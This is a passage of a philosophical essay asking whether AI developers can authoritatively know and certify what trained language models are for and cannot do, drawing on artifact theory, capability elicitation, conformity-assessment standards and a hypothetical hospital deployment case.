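# Can developers authoritatively know the functions and limits of trained AI systems?

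## The question and the argument it tests

People ordinarily treat the maker of a tool as the best authority on it. Someone who wants to know what a pressure cooker is for, or how much pressure it can hold, reads the manufacturer's manual. Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) publish similar documents that state what a system is for, what it can do and where it falls short. But many current AI systems get their abilities from training, in which a computer adjusts a very large set of numbers until the system does well on examples. No engineer writes the instructions that produce their behaviour. Whether developers can still describe these systems with a maker's authority is partly a question in the philosophy of artifacts and partly a question about evidence.

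The disputed claim, *maker's authority*, is that makers cannot be badly wrong about what they have made, because they made it. This could be false even if developers usually know more about their systems than strangers do. A developer who learned a model's weaknesses by testing it has good evidence, but an outsider with the same access could gather the same evidence.

### Artifacts and functions

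An *artifact* is an object that someone makes intentionally for some purpose. The entry *Artifact* in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces this definition to Aristotle, who held that a crafted thing originates in a form in the maker's mind. The entry divides the definition into three conditions. Someone must produce the object intentionally, which excludes the shavings a woodcarver leaves on the floor. The maker must modify some material, which excludes a stick thrown for a dog. The maker must also have a further purpose, which excludes the scraps left when a person tears up paper for no particular reason. The entry lists software among the less tangible candidates. A language model seems to meet all three conditions, since a company produces it deliberately, by altering stored numbers, to use or sell it. But intentional work can also have unintended results, such as the woodcarver's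 shavings, and a trained model may contain some too.

A *function* is what a thing is for, and it sets a standard that the thing can fail to meet. A can opener is defective if it will not open cans, but a stone is not. Philosophers disagree about whether functions come from designers' intentions and plans, from users, from a history of selection and copying, or from the part a thing plays in a larger system. *A Trustworthiness-based Metaphysics of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2025) illustrates the last view with a spam filter inside an email system.

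### The hospital example

In a hypothetical case, a developer trains a general-purpose language model and licenses it to a hospital. The developer names one task in the instructions for use: turning the notes of a patient's stay into a discharge summary for the patient's family doctor. The developer tested the system on summarising and found the results good. The developer also wrote that the system is not for diagnosis, and did not test it on diagnosis. A clinician reads each summary before it leaves the hospital.

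After some months, doctors on the wards start pasting in the notes of undiagnosed patients and asking which conditions might explain the symptoms. Many of the suggestions are useful and some are wrong. The hospital's managers did not plan this use, and the developer learns of it only later.

The case is plausible. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), which more than 100 independent experts wrote from evidence published before December 2025, found that general-purpose systems could already list possible diagnoses. In some simulated settings, the systems were more accurate than physicians, but they lacked the reliability and consistency that real clinical work requires.

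Under the EU's AI Act, whose definitions appear in the European Commission's *Article 3*, the developer is the "provider" and the hospital is the "deployer". The "intended purpose" is the use that the provider intends, as specified in its instructions, sales materials, statements and technical documentation. Diagnosis on the wards would probably count as "reasonably foreseeable misuse", meaning use outside the intended purpose that may result from foreseeable human behaviour. The Act defines a system's "performance" as its ability to achieve its intended purpose, so correct diagnoses would not count towards this system's performance in the legal sense. Yet the same article defines a general-purpose AI *model*, like the one in the hospital's product, by its ability to perform a wide range of distinct tasks competently, without mentioning anyone's intentions.

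### Capacities and limits

A *capacity*, or *capability*, is what a thing can do under stated conditions, whether or not anyone intended it. In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, Harding and Sharadin (2024) propose that a model has a capability when it would reliably succeed at the task if it "tried", a word they then replace with a technical condition. They illustrate the difficulty of testing for a capability with an imaginary man, Kevin, who may or may not be able to tell Ming dynasty vases from forgeries. One correct verdict could be luck, and a wrong one in a badly lit room does not show that he lacks the skill. Even a perfect score is weak evidence if he has seen the same vases before and memorised their labels.

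Language models raise the same problems. The same model can fail at a task when a request is worded one way and succeed when it is worded another. Success can also be accidental. If a user tells a model to output 57 whatever the question, and then asks for 23 + 34, the model can give the right answer without doing any addition. A claim about a model's capacity should therefore specify the task, what counts as success, and the background conditions, such as the wording of prompts and the tools attached to the model. *Elicitation* is the effort to find the conditions that bring out a model's best performance, sometimes with further training.

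A *limit* is something a system cannot do, or cannot do reliably, under stated conditions. The last three words do a lot of work. Harding and Sharadin suggest that machine learning practitioners implicitly understand ability as follows, where M is a model, X a task and B a set of background conditions:

- M can do X if there is *some* B under which M reliably does X.

They criticise this account because it counts coincidental success, but it does reveal an asymmetry. Denying the claim means saying that M does not reliably do X under *any* B. One effective prompt can refute that denial, while even a long list of failed prompts leaves others untried. A narrower claim, such as "With the hospital's standard prompt, the system omits medicines from more than one summary in fifty", is easier to check because a tester can sample the conditions it covers.

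A limit also differs from a prohibited use. When the developer writes that the system is not for diagnosis, that sets a rule for the hospital's staff but doesn't establish whether the system would diagnose well or badly.

So three claims about the hospital's system need separate treatment:

- It is *supposed to* summarise discharge notes.
- It *can* suggest plausible diagnoses.
- It *cannot* reliably recognise rare diseases from ward notes.

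Any of them could be true while the others are false, and each needs different evidence. The developer's plans or the hospital's practice might support the claim about summaries, depending on which theory of function is right. Successful trials support the claim about diagnoses. The claim about rare diseases needs both failed trials and a reason to think that better elicitation would not change the outcome.

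### Certification

In the broad sense, *certification* is a formal statement that a system has a specified property, and others may rely on that statement. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) defines it more narrowly in *Conformity assessment*, as written assurance from an *independent* body that a product, process, service or system meets specific requirements.

ISO/IEC's vocabulary standard *Conformity assessment* (2020) sorts assessments by who performs them. A first-party assessment comes from the organisation that provides the object, a second-party assessment from someone with a user's interest in it, and a third-party assessment from someone independent of the provider who has no such interest. In the hospital case these would be the developer, the hospital and, say, an outside laboratory. A supplier's own formal statement is called a "declaration". The entry *first-party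 attestation* (2018) in Electropedia, an online dictionary of technical terms, advises against "self-certification" because readers might confuse it with a statement from a certification body.

Under the narrow usage, developers can never certify their own systems, but the same question arises whatever word we use. When a developer formally states what a system is for and what it cannot do, are others entitled to rely on that statement because it comes from the maker? Gaia-X's *Attestation* reproduces the ISO/IEC standard's definition, in which an attestation conveys assurance that an object fulfils *specified requirements*. Somebody therefore has to specify the requirements first, and "fit for summarising" is not yet specific enough to test.

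### How a language model is made

In conventional software, engineers write rules that the computer follows. In *Developing a Grounded View of AI*, Mao and Hong (2025) describe such a program as built to a design specification, so that its behaviour is predictable from preset rules. They contrast it with AI programs, whose behaviour nobody can fully specify in advance. The contrast is slightly overstated, since conventional programs also surprise the people who write them, but there is a real difference in how the two are made.

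Developers of a language model begin with an *architecture*, the general form of the computation. Most now choose the transformer, a type of neural network. A neural network consists of layers of simple processing units, and each connection between units has a strength, called a *weight*. The transformer adds a mechanism called attention, which lets the model draw on the most relevant other words as it processes each word. At this stage the weights hold no useful information.

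Next comes a *training objective*, a numerical measure of success. For most language models it is the prediction of the next piece of text. Software first cuts text into *tokens*, which are words or parts of words. Given a list of tokens, the network computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and a standard formula turns the scores into probabilities. If p<sub>θ</sub> stands for these probabilities, θ for all the weights and x<sub>1</sub>, x<sub>2</sub>, … for the tokens of a text, training tries to make the following quantity small:

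L(θ) = −Σ<sub>t</sub> log p<sub>θ</sub>(x<sub>t</sub> | x<sub>1</sub>, …, x<sub>t−1</sub>)

L is large when the model gives low probability to the tokens that come next. The formula contains no term for summarising, translating or diagnosing. The model acquires any such abilities in this phase because they help it predict text.

The *data* come from the developers too. After each batch of text, an algorithm calculates how a small change in each weight would alter L and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers L. Repeating this over an enormous body of text is called *pre-training*. Developers then tune the model further in *post-training*. They may show it examples of good answers, train it to favour the better of two answers, or use reinforcement learning, which strengthens the tendencies that lead to rewarded outputs. Finally they, or another company, build the model into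 a system with an interface, filters and other software. The hospital licenses a system of this sort.

The division of labour is unusually easy to see in Olmo 3, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, because the institute released the data, code and intermediate versions along with the finished models. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports pre-training on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, then training on 100 billion tokens chosen to strengthen mathematics, code and general knowledge, and then on another 50 or 100 billion, depending on the size of the model, to extend the length of text it can handle. The developers chose these mixtures, the order of the stages and the rewards used later in training. Training the larger model, which has 32 billion weights, took about 56 days on 1,024 specialised chips.

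The developers did not choose the final weights, and much of their work was finding out what their choices had done. To save computing power, they trained small models first to make decisions about data. But small models can score no better than chance on some tasks, and the differences between them can be lost in statistical noise, so the team had to devise substitute measures. For one stage, they did two training runs in parallel, merged the results and used evaluations to pick which version to keep. In post-training, they ran each stage several times with different settings.

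On AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, the 32-billion-weight Olmo 3.1 Think scored 78.1, while an Olmo 2 model of the same size scored 0.9. On PopQA, a test of factual knowledge, the newer model scored 30.9 and the older one 37.2. The developers set out to improve mathematics, so they had some idea of what the training would do, but they could not work out either score from the training recipe and had to run the tests. The recipe is public, so secrecy cannot explain the gap between knowing how someone made the model and knowing what it can do.

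Developers have also had to investigate *how* their models do things. In *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), the AI company Anthropic wrote that the strategies its models learn "arrive inscrutable to us, the model's developers". Its researchers expected to show that Claude 3.5 Haiku did not plan ahead when writing rhyming verse, but they found candidate rhymes already active inside the network before the second line began. When they suppressed the concept "rabbit", the line ended in "habit" instead. For the sum 36 + 59, they found that one computational path estimated the answer and another determined its last digit, a method nobody had programmed. Anthropic added that its technique captured only a fraction of the computation, even on short prompts, and took hours of human effort for a few dozen words. The researchers were studying a model their own company had built,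 much as scientists study a natural object.

### The argument from making

The case for developers' authority can now be stated as five numbered premises, although the third and the fifth are meant to follow from the ones before them:

1. Designers' intentions or plans fix an artifact's function.
2. Designers know their own intentions and plans.
3. So designers know the artifact's function with authority.
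4. Knowing the function brings knowledge of the artifact's limits.
5. So designers may certify both the function and the limits.

According to the argument, the developer of the hospital system knows with authority that the system's function is to summarise discharge notes, because the developer knows that it intended this. The developer would therefore also know where the system's abilities end, and could certify both that the system is for summarising and that it cannot be relied on for diagnosis. But the developer never tested diagnosis, so it does not know whether the system is unreliable for that use. A warning against diagnostic use may still be prudent.

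Premise 4 is more plausible for older technology. The designer of a pressure cooker chooses the wall thickness and valve setting so that the pot will hold its working pressure. The calculation that shows it will hold also indicates roughly when it will burst, so the designer learns the function and the limit together. The developer of a language model has no comparable calculation to predict from the weights which tasks the system will fail at. The step to premise 5 also has a gap, because it assumes that knowledge is enough to entitle someone to certify. The standards bodies' insistence on independence suggests otherwise, since a supplier may know the truth about a product and still have reasons to distort it.

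The next section, "Whether making a thing gives special knowledge of it", tests premises 2 and 3. Premise 1 depends on which theory of function is correct. "Functions set by designers' plans for use" gives the account most favourable to it, and "Functions set by operation, by users and by training" gives the rival accounts. "Capabilities that developers did not anticipate" and "Unanticipated failures and the idea of malfunction" test premise 4's link from function to limits against the main evidence. "Showing that a system cannot do something" covers what knowing a limit would require. "What developers know that outsiders do not" examines whether records and privileged access could support premises 4 and 5 where making the system alone does not. "Who may certify what a system is for and what it cannot do" examines premise 5, and "What the arguments and evidence support" gives the verdict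 on the whole argument.

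## Whether making a thing gives special knowledge of it

The idea that makers understand their products in a way nobody else can is centuries old. Thomas Hobbes, the seventeenth-century English philosopher, held that people can have demonstrative knowledge of geometry and politics because they draw the figures and set up the commonwealths themselves. They did not make the natural world, so they can only reason from its effects back to possible causes. Giambattista Vico, writing in Naples in the early eighteenth century, argued more generally that the true and the made are interchangeable. In his view, only God fully understands nature, because God made it, but people can understand mathematics and, he later added, their own laws and institutions. Historians call this the *maker's-knowledge tradition*.

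Geometry is the tradition's best example, because whoever defines a circle cannot later learn that circles are something else. But it also exposes a weakness, since someone can define a circle without knowing everything that follows from the definition. Hobbes believed he had found a way to square the circle, or construct a square of the same area with only a ruler and compass, which mathematicians later proved impossible.

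The British philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe gave the idea a narrower form in her book *Intention*. She argued that people usually know what they are doing without observing themselves, and she called this *practical knowledge*. In her example, a man goes round a town with a shopping list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. If the purchases don't match the list, the man has made a mistake in his shopping, but if they don't match the detective's notes, the mistake is in the notes. A developer's statement of what a system is for is like the shopping list, because it expresses an intention. A developer's statement of what the system can do is like the detective's notes, and a test of the system can prove it wrong.

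### Thomasson's argument

The American philosopher Amie Thomasson developed a detailed modern version of the maker's claim in *Realism and Human Kinds* (2003). On a realist view of natural kinds such as gold, everyone could be ignorant of what makes something gold, and everything anyone believes about the nature of gold could be false. Thomasson argues that artifact kinds are different because they cannot exist unless somebody has a roughly correct idea of them.

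Thomasson begins with what it takes to intend to make something. Suppose an inventor says she is making a whitzool but, when asked what a whitzool is, can only answer "one of these". Thomasson calls this a bad joke. If the inventor were serious, we would doubt that she was making any kind of thing at all. To intend to make a K, where K is some kind of artifact, a person needs a *substantive concept* of Ks, one with enough content to settle what would count as success. The concept may include features of function, structure, appearance or history, and it need not be a strict definition. In a related example that Thomasson borrows from the psychologist Paul Bloom, a person can turn a penny into a pawn just by deciding to use it as one, but only if they know the rules of chess.

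Thomasson requires makers to largely succeed in making what they intend, though they need not succeed completely. If a potter tries to make a cup and the wheel flings the wet clay at the walls, there is no cup. If she ends up with a roughly cup-shaped object that leaks through a gap in its base, she may have made a bad cup.

Thomasson combines these conditions in her *dependence principle* for strict artifact kinds, which is that something is a K if and only if it is the product of a largely successful intention to make a K. A maker has that intention only if she has a substantive concept of Ks that matches the concept of earlier makers, if there were any, and intends to realise it by giving the object the relevant features. *Strict* kinds are those for which experts share exact criteria, such as double-breasted waistcoats or Peking duck. For looser kinds such as bottles and keys, whose makers'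 ideas have drifted over time, Thomasson requires only that the maker's concept largely overlap with that of some group of earlier makers, and she offers the principle only as a necessary condition.

For strict kinds, her argument runs as follows:

1. An object is a K only if someone made it with a largely successful intention to make a K.
2. Nobody can intend to make a K without a substantive concept of what Ks are.
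3. The intention largely succeeds only if the object has most of the features in that concept.
4. So every K largely fits its maker's concept of Ks.
5. So the makers of Ks cannot be massively wrong about what Ks are.

The reasoning is valid, but the guarantee in step 5 depends on how failures are classified. When a product strays too far from the maker's concept of a K, Thomasson concludes that it is not a K, rather than that the maker was wrong about Ks. The potter with clay on her walls has failed to make a cup, so she has not learned anything surprising about cups. Her concept of a cup cannot be wrong because her failures do not count as cups, but for the same reason, having the concept does not let her know whether the thing on the wheel is a cup.

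### What a maker can still get wrong

In *Artifacts and Human Concepts* (2007), Thomasson describes the inventor of a new kind of artifact as setting the criteria of success for her own work, so there is nothing for her to get right or wrong about what the kind is. Koslicki's *Artifacts and the Limits of Agentive Authority* (2023) explains this with Thomasson's comparison to parents naming a child, who cannot be mistaken about the name. But Koslicki adds that, on the same account, the inventor may fail to give the object the features she intended, and may not notice the failure. For example, the inventor of the first can-opener decides what a can-opener has to do, but she may build one that does not open cans and believe that it does until she tries it.

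Thomasson draws a further limit in reply to a story by the philosopher James Nelson. In the story, the things we call pencils are really devices aliens use to monitor humans, and the aliens have created the illusion that they are useful for writing. Thomasson replies that the makers are the aliens, who know what they have made, and not the people who think they make pencils. So although makers have some infallible knowledge of the kinds of things they make, anyone can be wrong about whether they are a maker. A company may be sure of what it means by "a system that summarises discharge notes" and still be wrong to think it has built one.

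Lynne Rudder Baker and Simon Evnine also tie artifacts to intentions, but they require the first example of a new kind to be able to perform that kind's function, as Solís (2025) points out in *Artifacts' Intention-Essentialism and The Production of Negative and Queer Objects*. If they are right, a developer who never ran its system would have no grounds for saying it had made a summariser.

Many facts about an artifact also don't depend on the concept behind it. Thomasson grants that an object's weight, flammability and chemical properties depend on its physical make-up, whatever anyone believes about them. She says the same about effects, such as the influence of the printing press on religion in Europe, which historians have to investigate. The rate at which the hospital's system misses rare diseases is another such fact. It depends on the model's weights, the notes that doctors paste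 in and how they word their questions, not on any decision about what would count as a good discharge summary. Thomasson's argument therefore does not support premise 4 of the argument from making, which moves from knowing a function to knowing limits. At most, it supports premise 3, the claim that designers know the function with authority.

### Whether users can overrule the maker

Premise 3 faces its own difficulty, since people often use things in ways their makers never intended. The philosopher Hilary Kornblith imagined that the maker of the first carabiner had one purpose for it and all later users had another. In Koslicki's more detailed version, the maker wanted emergency brass knuckles, while everyone else wanted a quick, secure connector. Kornblith thought the users' purpose would probably prevail. The maker could not settle the matter by insisting, "I know what these things are;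 after all, I made them", because the word "carabiner" belongs to a public language.

Koslicki borrows another example from the philosophers Massimiliano Carrara and Pieter Vermaas. Suppose Alexander Graham Bell meant the telephone as an aid for people with impaired hearing, and later users came to treat it as a way to talk over long distances. If makers' intentions fix what a thing is, every telephone built to Bell's pattern is essentially a hearing aid. This conclusion is hard to accept, and Koslicki considers several ways to avoid it.

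One reply is to describe Bell's intention more generally. Perhaps he meant to make a device that turns sound into electrical signals and left its use open, in which case his intention doesn't conflict with the users' purposes. Koslicki objects that this misdescribes what guided him, since in the story he had a specific use in mind. Another reply is to add the users' function to the maker's, so that telephones are for both purposes. But this puts today's hearing aids and telephones in the same kind, with the hearing aids closer to what Bell intended. A defender could also let either makers' or users' intentions determine the kind, but then there is no way to decide between those intentions when they conflict.

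The most interesting reply treats users as makers. In *The Historicity of Artifacts* (2022), Evnine argues that using a thing can be a way of making something new. He defines *counter-use* as a deliberate practice, usually shared by a community, that aims to change the norms for using an object. Koslicki illustrates it with a slur that another group of speakers adopts and uses without contempt. Evnine thinks that if the new practice takes hold, a new word has come into existence, with the same spelling and sound as the old one. On this view, Bell's users made the long-distance telephone out of the hearing aid he had made.

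Evnine's reply keeps the connection between making and authority, but gives the authority to people who neither designed nor built the device. In the hospital, doctors who deliberately established the system as a diagnostic aid, with shared standards for what counts as a useful suggestion, could count as the makers of that aid. The developer would then have no special say over what the aid is for. Doctors who paste in notes because it is convenient, without meaning to change any norm, would not yet have made anything, and their diagnostic questions would be an unusual use of a summariser.

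An example from climbing shows the difference between what a device is for and how it performs. Juvshik, in *On the Social Nature of Artifacts*, takes it from the philosopher Marcel Scheele. Manufacturers made the figure-eight, a metal device that works by friction, for abseiling (descending a rope under control), but climbers also began to use it for belaying (holding the rope that protects a partner). Belaying with it is slightly less safe, because it can act as a lever on the carabiner and break the carabiner's lock if the force falls there. Climbers disagree about whether the risk is acceptable, but many use it for belaying anyway, and some manufacturers have sold it for both purposes. Scheele concludes that the figure-eight has really become a belaying device. Even if he is right, climbers' acceptance changed only what the device is for, not the leverage it can put on the lock.

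In *Against Artifactual Epistemic Privilege*, Verdejo (2014) attacks Thomasson's guarantee more directly, with a story about an inventor called Caroline, whose community has never had sofas. She imagines a comfortable seat larger than an armchair, builds one, and calls it a "sofa". She dies just after leaving a note on it saying it is for sitting. In one version of the story, people believe the note and fill their living rooms with sofas. In the other, they decide that the object must be a work of art or a religious object, put it in a museum and make copies, many of which would collapse under a person's weight. Verdejo calls these objects "safos" and argues that in the second version Caroline made the first safo and was wrong about what she had made.

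Verdejo's argument relies on *anti-individualism*, the view that a person's concepts depend partly on their physical and social surroundings. The philosopher Tyler Burge's best-known example is a patient who thinks he has arthritis in his thigh. The patient has a false belief about arthritis, not a true belief about some private disease, because he shares the word with a community whose experts use it only for conditions of the joints. Verdejo extends this reasoning to Caroline, arguing that she cannot have had the concept of a sofa because there are never any sofas in the second community.

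The extension is questionable because Burge's patient defers to existing experts, while Caroline has none to defer to. Verdejo therefore has to let events after her death determine what she was thinking while she worked. He accepts this consequence because he holds that social surroundings have a history. It is at least as natural to think that Caroline made a sofa and her neighbours misunderstood it. Verdejo replies that if Caroline is an authority simply because she refuses to defer to anyone, she has the same authority over every other concept she refuses to share, including concepts of things she never made. Her privilege would then have nothing to do with being a maker. This argument is stronger than the story because it shows how limited the privilege is. An inventor knows what she meant by "sofa" much as anyone knows what they mean by a word they have coined.

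Thomasson has since given other people a larger role. In a 2014 paper she argued that the makers of many artifacts intend them to be subject to public norms, so that an audience will recognise how to treat them. A flag and a dishcloth may be similar pieces of fabric, but using the flag to clean pots breaks a norm. Juvshik infers that a maker in such a social setting presumably could not infallibly set the features of a new kind. Even Thomasson's earlier paper confines makers' privilege over loose kinds to the kinds "of their own time and tradition". A developer can therefore speak with authority about the standard it set at the time of release, but it would have to find out whether that standard still governs the system after a year on the wards.

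### When everyone is wrong about what a thing can do

Makers and users disagree in the carabiner and telephone cases, but in Koslicki's amulet case they agree and are all mistaken. An artisan invents an object to hang around the neck, believing that it will ward off evil spirits, and other people copy it and wear it for the same reason. Evil spirits do not exist, so no amulet has ever warded them off. Koslicki argues that classifying these objects by a power they do not have would be a mistake, and suggests that they might really be jewellery.

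An account based on users does no better here than one based on makers, because the users share the artisan's belief. The philosopher Beth Preston, who grounds functions in patterns of use and reproduction, allows that warding off spirits can be an amulet's function if it best explains why people keep making and wearing amulets. Evnine normally requires that an invention be able to do its job, but he allows a new kind to come into existence if enough people around the maker accept that the object works. Koslicki objects that both views rule out the possibility that a whole community has misclassified its artifacts.

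Her objection is not decisive. We can say that amulets are *for* warding off spirits and that they all fail, just as we can say that a useless medicine is for treating colds. Calling them jewellery hides the failure, because jewellery isn't defective if it doesn't repel spirits. But nobody in this debate disputes that the artisan knows exactly what she wants the amulet to do and is completely wrong about what it can do, which is the point that matters most for developers. Wide acceptance does not correct the error. If a developer and a whole hospital believed that a system could detect early sepsis in ward notes, their agreement might establish what the system was for, but it would not be evidence that the system worked.

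### The hospital's system and the "helpful assistant"

On Thomasson's account, developers can be the makers of a trained model even though an algorithm sets its weights. She counts as makers those who are responsible for production, including designers of manufacturing machinery who never touch the product and customers who order a product under a quite specific description. A hospital that commissioned a summariser in enough detail could therefore also be a maker. But training a model differs from designing a bottling plant, because no developer decides the final weights in the way the plant's designers decide the shape of the bottle.

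The developer of a system that summarises discharge notes seems to have a substantive concept of what it is making. A good summary tells the family doctor what was wrong with the patient, which medicines to continue and what should happen next, and it adds nothing that is not in the notes. But the developer did not invent these criteria. Doctors wrote discharge summaries long before language models existed, and Thomasson requires a later maker's concept to match that of earlier makers, so the developer's authority here depends on theirs. If the developer thought that a summary could leave out the medicines a patient had stopped taking, experienced clinicians could reasonably reply that it had misunderstood what a discharge summary is.

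The general-purpose model underneath the system is a harder case. Suppose the developer trained it to be "a helpful assistant". That phrase has more content than "one of these", because it rules out a model that produces gibberish, or one that answers a question by adding more questions, as a network trained only to continue text might. Thomasson allows concepts to be vague and to consist of a loose cluster of features, so "a helpful assistant" probably qualifies as a substantive concept, though only barely.

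But Thomasson's guarantee can give developers no more knowledge than their concept contains, and this concept contains little. If the developer can be sure only that whatever it made is largely helpful when people ask for things, it cannot tell from that whether suggesting a diagnosis is part of the job, or whether it is more helpful to answer a worried patient's question or to decline. Like the general description of Bell's purpose, such a broad intention excludes so little that hardly any later use can conflict with it. The hospital would learn more from a detailed concept, but the finished model could more easily fall short of it, so the developer cannot have both an informative description and a guarantee against error.

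It is also unclear whose concept it is. Premise 2 of the argument from making, that designers know their own intentions and plans, is plausible for a potter working alone, but a large model has many makers. Juvshik discusses the philosopher David Pearce's study of design teams, which gives the example of meetings at the car company Honda where everyone's opinion has equal weight and the group ends with a plan and a list of tasks. Members can still have different ideas of what they are building, and the team may accept a component that its own designer considers a failure. Similarly, one engineer might think of a helpful assistant as one that follows instructions, while a colleague thinks of it as one that sometimes refuses. Each knows what she intends herself, but she may have to read the documentation to find out what the company intends.

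Whether a trained model is an intended product or a by-product depends on which of its features we consider. Thomasson does not count scrap as an artifact, but she notes that some terms pick out artifacts by features nobody intended. Factory "seconds", for example, are intended products, but people call them seconds because of their flaws. Developers intend to make a language model, and probably a helpful assistant. But Anthropic's researchers found that one of the company's models adds 36 and 59 along two separate paths, which its developers did not intend.

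The comparison with scrap is flawed because a carpenter can sweep away the shavings and keep the table, whereas a model's unplanned abilities are in the same weights as its planned ones. Thomasson's example of a path across a field is a closer comparison. Each walker wants only to cross the field, and together they wear a path that none of them set out to make. An ability to suggest diagnoses may form in a similar way during pre-training.

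Unlike the walkers, developers expect abilities to form and want them to. They are more like the founder of a town who lays out streets and hopes that shops will open. She intends there to be shops, but not the bakery on the corner in particular, and she has to visit the street to learn that it is there. Similarly, a developer may intend its model to be useful in medicine without intending, or knowing about, its ability to suggest causes for a rash. The model is an intended product with some features that its makers chose, some that they hoped for only in general terms, and some that they never considered. Maker's authority covers the choices, but it does not extend to a feature merely because it appears in something the developer meant to make.

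Thomasson's remark about the whitzool suggests a more radical doubt. Thomasson thinks that someone who cannot say what she is making may be just "messing around". A team that trained a large network purely to see what it would do might fit this description. But Thomasson adds in a note that makers need not start with a complete plan, and that their ideas can form while they are messing around, as long as at some stage they develop a substantive concept by which to judge the final product. Much AI development fits this account fairly well. A team may begin with little more than the aim of predicting text, examine what the model can do, decide that it should become an assistant, and use post-training and evaluations to bring it closer to that idea, in which case the team has made an assistant by Thomasson's standard.

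The allowance weakens the developer's claim to special knowledge. A team that forms its concept by watching the model learns about the model's abilities by observation, as an outsider with the same access could. The team may also fit the concept to the result. If it lists what the model already does well and calls that the goal, the model is certain to meet the goal, but the list adds nothing to what the tests had shown.

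Now suppose the hospital's developer hears about the diagnoses on the wards and adds "diagnostic support" to its sales material without changing the system. Thomasson's allowance does not cover this, because the developer formed the concept after finishing the work. The developer could answer that it has made something new by adopting what was already there. Solís describes a standard example, in which someone finds a piece of driftwood and uses it as a coffee table without altering it. Many philosophers who tie artifacts to intentions accept that this creates a table. Koslicki warns against making such creation too easy, since nobody can turn a pen into a thermometer by announcing that it is one. The driftwood can become a table because it is already flat and steady enough to hold a cup, and its new owner knows that from looking at it. The developer would likewise need to examine its system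 to find out whether it is good enough at diagnosis to be a diagnostic aid.

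## Functions set by designers' plans for use

Premise 1 says that designers' intentions or plans fix an artifact's function. Its simplest defence is the simple intentional theory, which holds that a thing's function is whatever its designer meant it to do. On this theory, a corkscrew is for pulling corks because somebody designed it for that, and it keeps that function when the screw snaps off. Likewise, the hospital's system is for summarising because its developer meant it to summarise, and nobody has to examine the system to find that out.

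The theory is too permissive, because people can intend almost anything. De Ridder (2006), in *The (Alleged) Inherent Normativity of Technological Explanations*, imagines a mad designer who sets out to build a spacecraft from matchsticks. If intention were enough, the result would have the function of travelling in space, even though a spacecraft could never be built from matchsticks. De Ridder argues that the problem is that the theory requires no evidence that the object can do what its designer wants. By the same reasoning, a company could give its chatbot the function of predicting earthquakes just by intending it to predict them.

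Designers also have more intentions than their products have functions. Vermaas and Houkes (2003), in *Developing Plans of Use*, describe an engineer who designs a laser-guided saw partly to prove her skill and partly to win her company a share of the market. She intends both, but neither is the saw's function. Looking only at results doesn't identify the function either, because saws also spread sawdust and that isn't what they are for. An AI company may likewise release a model to impress investors, but whether it succeeds is irrelevant to a user who gets a garbled summary.

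### Use plans

Pieter Vermaas and Wybo Houkes think that philosophers are wrong to start with functions. Someone who uses a hair dryer rarely thinks about its function. She wants dry hair and knows how to get it: fetch the dryer, plug it in, switch it on, move it so that warm air flows over her hair, switch it off, unplug it and put it back. This series of actions is a *use plan*. Only some of the steps have to follow a fixed order. She can unplug the dryer before or after switching it off, but not before her hair is dry.

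On this account, designing is primarily constructing and communicating a use plan. A designer starts from a goal users have, settles on the closest achievable version, and works out actions that would reach it. If the plan needs an object that doesn't exist yet, she also describes that object and how to make it. Afterwards she observes whether people who follow the plan reach the goal, and if they don't, she may revise the plan, the object or the explanation. Vermaas and Houkes offer this as a reconstruction of what a rational designer would do, and admit that real design work is messier.

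Designers can communicate their plans for use through manuals, advertisements, demonstrations and training courses, or through physical features such as handles, which people have learned to grasp. But some communication is necessary. As Vermaas and Houkes point out, nobody would hand a new nuclear power station to its crew with only the message that it produces electricity and a manual listing its parts.

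Use plans solve the problem of the saw. The goal of the saw's use plan is to cut wood, and the engineer's reputation plays no part in achieving that.

### The ICE theory

Houkes and Vermaas define functions in terms of these plans. They call the result the *ICE theory* because, as Houkes and Vermaas (2010), in *The ICE-function theory*, explain, it takes elements from intentional, causal-role and evolutionist theories of function. The formal version in Houkes and Vermaas (2009), *Produced to Use*, has five variables: a person *a*, an object *x*, a capacity Φ, a use plan *p* for *x*, and an account *A*, meaning the evidence or reasons available to the person. In slightly simplified wording, *a* justifiably ascribes the capacity to Φ to *x* as a function, relative to *p* and *A*, if and only if:

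- **I:** *a* believes that *x* can Φ, and that *p* reaches its goal partly because *x* can Φ.
- **C:** *a* can justify both beliefs on the basis of *A*.
- **E:** *a* has communicated *p* to other people and testified to these beliefs, or *a* has received *p* together with testimony that its designer holds them.

For blowing hot air to count as a hair dryer's function, the I condition requires its owner to believe that the dryer can blow hot air and that this helps to dry her hair. She may also believe that it hums, but she doesn't think the humming helps to dry her hair, so humming is not a function relative to her plan. It could be a function relative to another plan, since one of the two philosophers used a hair dryer's monotonous noise to soothe a baby. Likewise, aspirin is a painkiller in a plan to take an occasional high dose and a blood thinner in a plan to take a low dose every day.

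The C condition excludes the matchstick spacecraft. What counts as a good enough account depends on the person. De Ridder suggests that a novice can rely on the label or on what she has been told, someone who likes taking appliances apart can rely on a practical grasp of how they work, and an engineer will usually have scientific explanations and results from prototype tests. But a designer can't offer "I meant it to" as evidence that the object works, since the mad designer could say the same. Her word can justify other people's belief that it works only if she has better evidence than that for her own.

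The condition requires only that the belief be justified, so the belief can be false. In another of De Ridder's examples, a practical joker has secretly removed the microphone from a phone. The owner still has every reason to believe that the phone can carry her voice, so she is justified in ascribing that function to it. Once she discovers the joke, she no longer believes this, and the I condition as stated would imply that the phone has lost its function. De Ridder therefore proposes amending the condition to require the belief that *x* has *or should have* the capacity.

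The E condition requires that someone worked out the plan and passed it on, as happened with the hair dryer, whose owner learned the plan from the packaging, a parent or an advertisement. Cars reliably make noise and pollute the air, but no designer has passed on a plan that relies on either effect. *Two models for philosophy of engineering* (Vermaas, 2017) words the condition more strictly, requiring that the plan's designers also selected the object for the capacity. The difference matters for trained models, which often have abilities that nobody was looking for when choosing which version to release.

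The ICE theory gives developers less than premise 3 attributes to them. Developers may know their own plans without investigation, as premise 2 holds, but a plan gives an object a function only once someone has grounds for believing that the object can play its part in the plan. Developers therefore have to know something about a system's capacities before they can justifiably say what it is for. Premise 4 reverses this order by deriving knowledge of limits from knowledge of function. The C condition also requires evidence only that the object can do one thing in one kind of setting. A developer who has tested a model on a thousand discharge summaries has good grounds for expecting it to do well on similar ones, but much weaker grounds for any claim about its performance on psychiatric notes or notes in another language.

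### Learning functions from other people

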